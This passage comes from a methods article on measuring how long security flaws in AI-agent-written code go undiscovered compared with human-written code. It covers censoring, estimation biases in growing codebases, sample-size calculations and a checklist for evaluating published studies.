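| A user reported the flaw in month 4, and maintainers fixed it in month 5 | Discovered at 4 months, repaired at 5 |
| A programmer unknowingly deleted the flaw in month 7 | Ended at 7 months with no known discovery |
| The flaw is still live and nobody has reported it | Unnoticed for at least 12 months (right-censored) |

The researchers can report the third flaw as soon as they confirm it, because they have already recorded its 12 months. They shouldn't search the same repository again for this study. Their report may prompt maintainers to look for similar flaws, and a second search would mostly find flaws that the first missed.

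In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) used much the same design for ordinary bugs. They took copies of 20 repositories as they stood on 1 January 2025 and identified 2,457 bugs in them that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Ten AI models then searched the old copies. The best run found 20.8% of the fixed bugs, and at most about 8% of any model's findings matched a fixed bug. Yet a panel of AI judges, checked against a human, considered 85% of the findings valid. Most of the real bugs the models found were therefore ones maintainers had not fixed.

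Paina and colleagues also found that different runs of the same model agreed with each other far more than with the maintainers, so the flaws an AI search finds may differ from those that maintainers or attackers would notice. A study that searched only with AI would measure how long AI-detectable flaws last, which is another reason to include human testers.

Searching late delays the first results by months, since code merged in the past has no authorship log. It also risks using models whose training data included the later fixes. Paina and colleagues removed the projects' history and blocked internet access, but this doesn't remove what a model has already learned. Yang and colleagues compared five models on flaws fixed before and after their training data ended. Four did somewhat worse on the later flaws and one did slightly better, but all the differences could have been due to chance.

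### Dividing existing flaws by new ones

One shortcut for estimating how long flaws last doesn't require tracking them over time, but it works only if the total number of flaws is steady. Suppose a search finds 600 live flaws in a group of projects, and 20 new ones enter the code each month. For the total to stay the same, 20 must also disappear each month, so the average flaw lasts 600 / 20 = 30 months.

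mean duration = number of live flaws / number introduced per month

If the search misses the same share of flaws in both counts, the missing share cancels out. But the formula assumes that the number of live flaws is stable. In fast-growing code, most flaws are too new to have ended, so there are few live flaws for the number now entering. If lifetimes are exponential with a mean of *m* months and the number of new flaws grows at a steady rate *g* per month, the shortcut gives:

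apparent duration = 1 / (1/*m* + *g*)

For code that doubles every three months, *g* is about 0.23.

| True mean duration | No growth | New flaws double every 12 months | New flaws double every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 months | 7.1 months | 3.2 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 10.1 months | 3.7 months |
| 48 months | 48 months | 12.7 months | 4.0 months |
| 120 months | 120 months | 15.1 months | 4.2 months |

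When the amount of code doubles every three months, the measured duration mostly reflects how fast the code is growing. Researchers could correct for this if they knew the growth rate *g* exactly, but small errors in *g* change the result a lot. If the true duration is 48 months, underestimating *g* by 5% gives a corrected duration of 31 months, and overestimating it by 5% gives 108 months.

The applications that Deng and colleagues collected violate the assumption in another way. Half of them went from first commit to last in about eight days or less, so their flaws entered the code within a short period.

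A safer way to estimate mean duration is to divide the number of live flaws by the number that disappear each month. If flaws are equally likely to disappear at any age, this is accurate even in growing code. With 600 live flaws and 12.5 disappearing each month, the mean duration is 48 months. But the monthly count has to include flaws removed by accident as well as those fixed deliberately, and researchers have to follow the code over time to count either.

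### How many discoveries the study needs

The power of a survival study depends on the number of events it observes, which here are discoveries. If the two groups are equally large, the usual formula is:

events needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)² ≈ 31.4 / (ln HR)²

HR is the true hazard ratio. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The table also shows how many flaws researchers would have to follow if flaws written by people went unnoticed for 48 months on average and flaws written by agents were found faster by the stated ratio.

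| True hazard ratio | Discoveries needed | Flaws to follow for one year | Flaws to follow for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | About 945 | About 3,930 | About 2,240 |
| 1.5 | About 191 | About 720 | About 410 |
| 2 | About 65 | About 210 | About 130 |

The number of flaws needed could be much higher. In Paina and colleagues' data, maintainers fixed only about 8% of the valid bugs that models found within 18 months. If maintainers discovered vulnerabilities at that rate, a study would need about 2,400 flaws to observe 191 discoveries.

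The formula also assumes that flaws are independent, but flaws in the same repository often aren't. With 31 shared repositories, Rahman and colleagues could detect only differences of about threefold or more between Devin's code and people's, even though the formula requires just 24 independent events to detect a threefold difference. Adding repositories therefore usually helps more than finding more flaws in the same ones.

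Existing collections of cases fall short of these requirements. If researchers matched each of the Vibe Security Radar's 78 cases with a flaw written by a human, they would have 156 events, enough to detect a hazard ratio of about 1.6. But truncation could make a true ratio of 2 appear to be about 1.04, as in the earlier example, and detecting a ratio that small would take about 20,000 events.

The 1,186 flaws that Deng and colleagues confirmed would be enough for the agent group, but their data don't record when the flaws were removed and include no human-written flaws for comparison. Yang and colleagues have introduction and repair dates for 265 flaws but don't separate the flaws by author.

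### Judging a published claim

Rahman and colleagues end their re-analysis with ten recommendations for studies of merged agent code. The questions below adapt several of these recommendations to vulnerabilities and add others about authorship and discovery.

1. Did the study follow confirmed vulnerabilities, or only lines or scanner warnings?
2. Did it start from all merged code, or only from flaws that someone had already fixed?
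3. How did the researchers decide who wrote the code, and how much unmarked agent code could be in the human group?
4. Does the result hold when they trace the flaws with a second method?
5. Did they compare agents and people in the same repositories and months, and how many repositories had both?
6. Do the confidence intervals allow for flaws in the same repository being related? If the study found no difference, how large a difference could it have missed?
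7. How much of the result comes from a few large commits or projects?
8. How long did they follow the code, and does a longer period change the answer or merely exclude newer changes?
9. Does the end date mark the discovery of the flaw, its repair or the deletion of the code?
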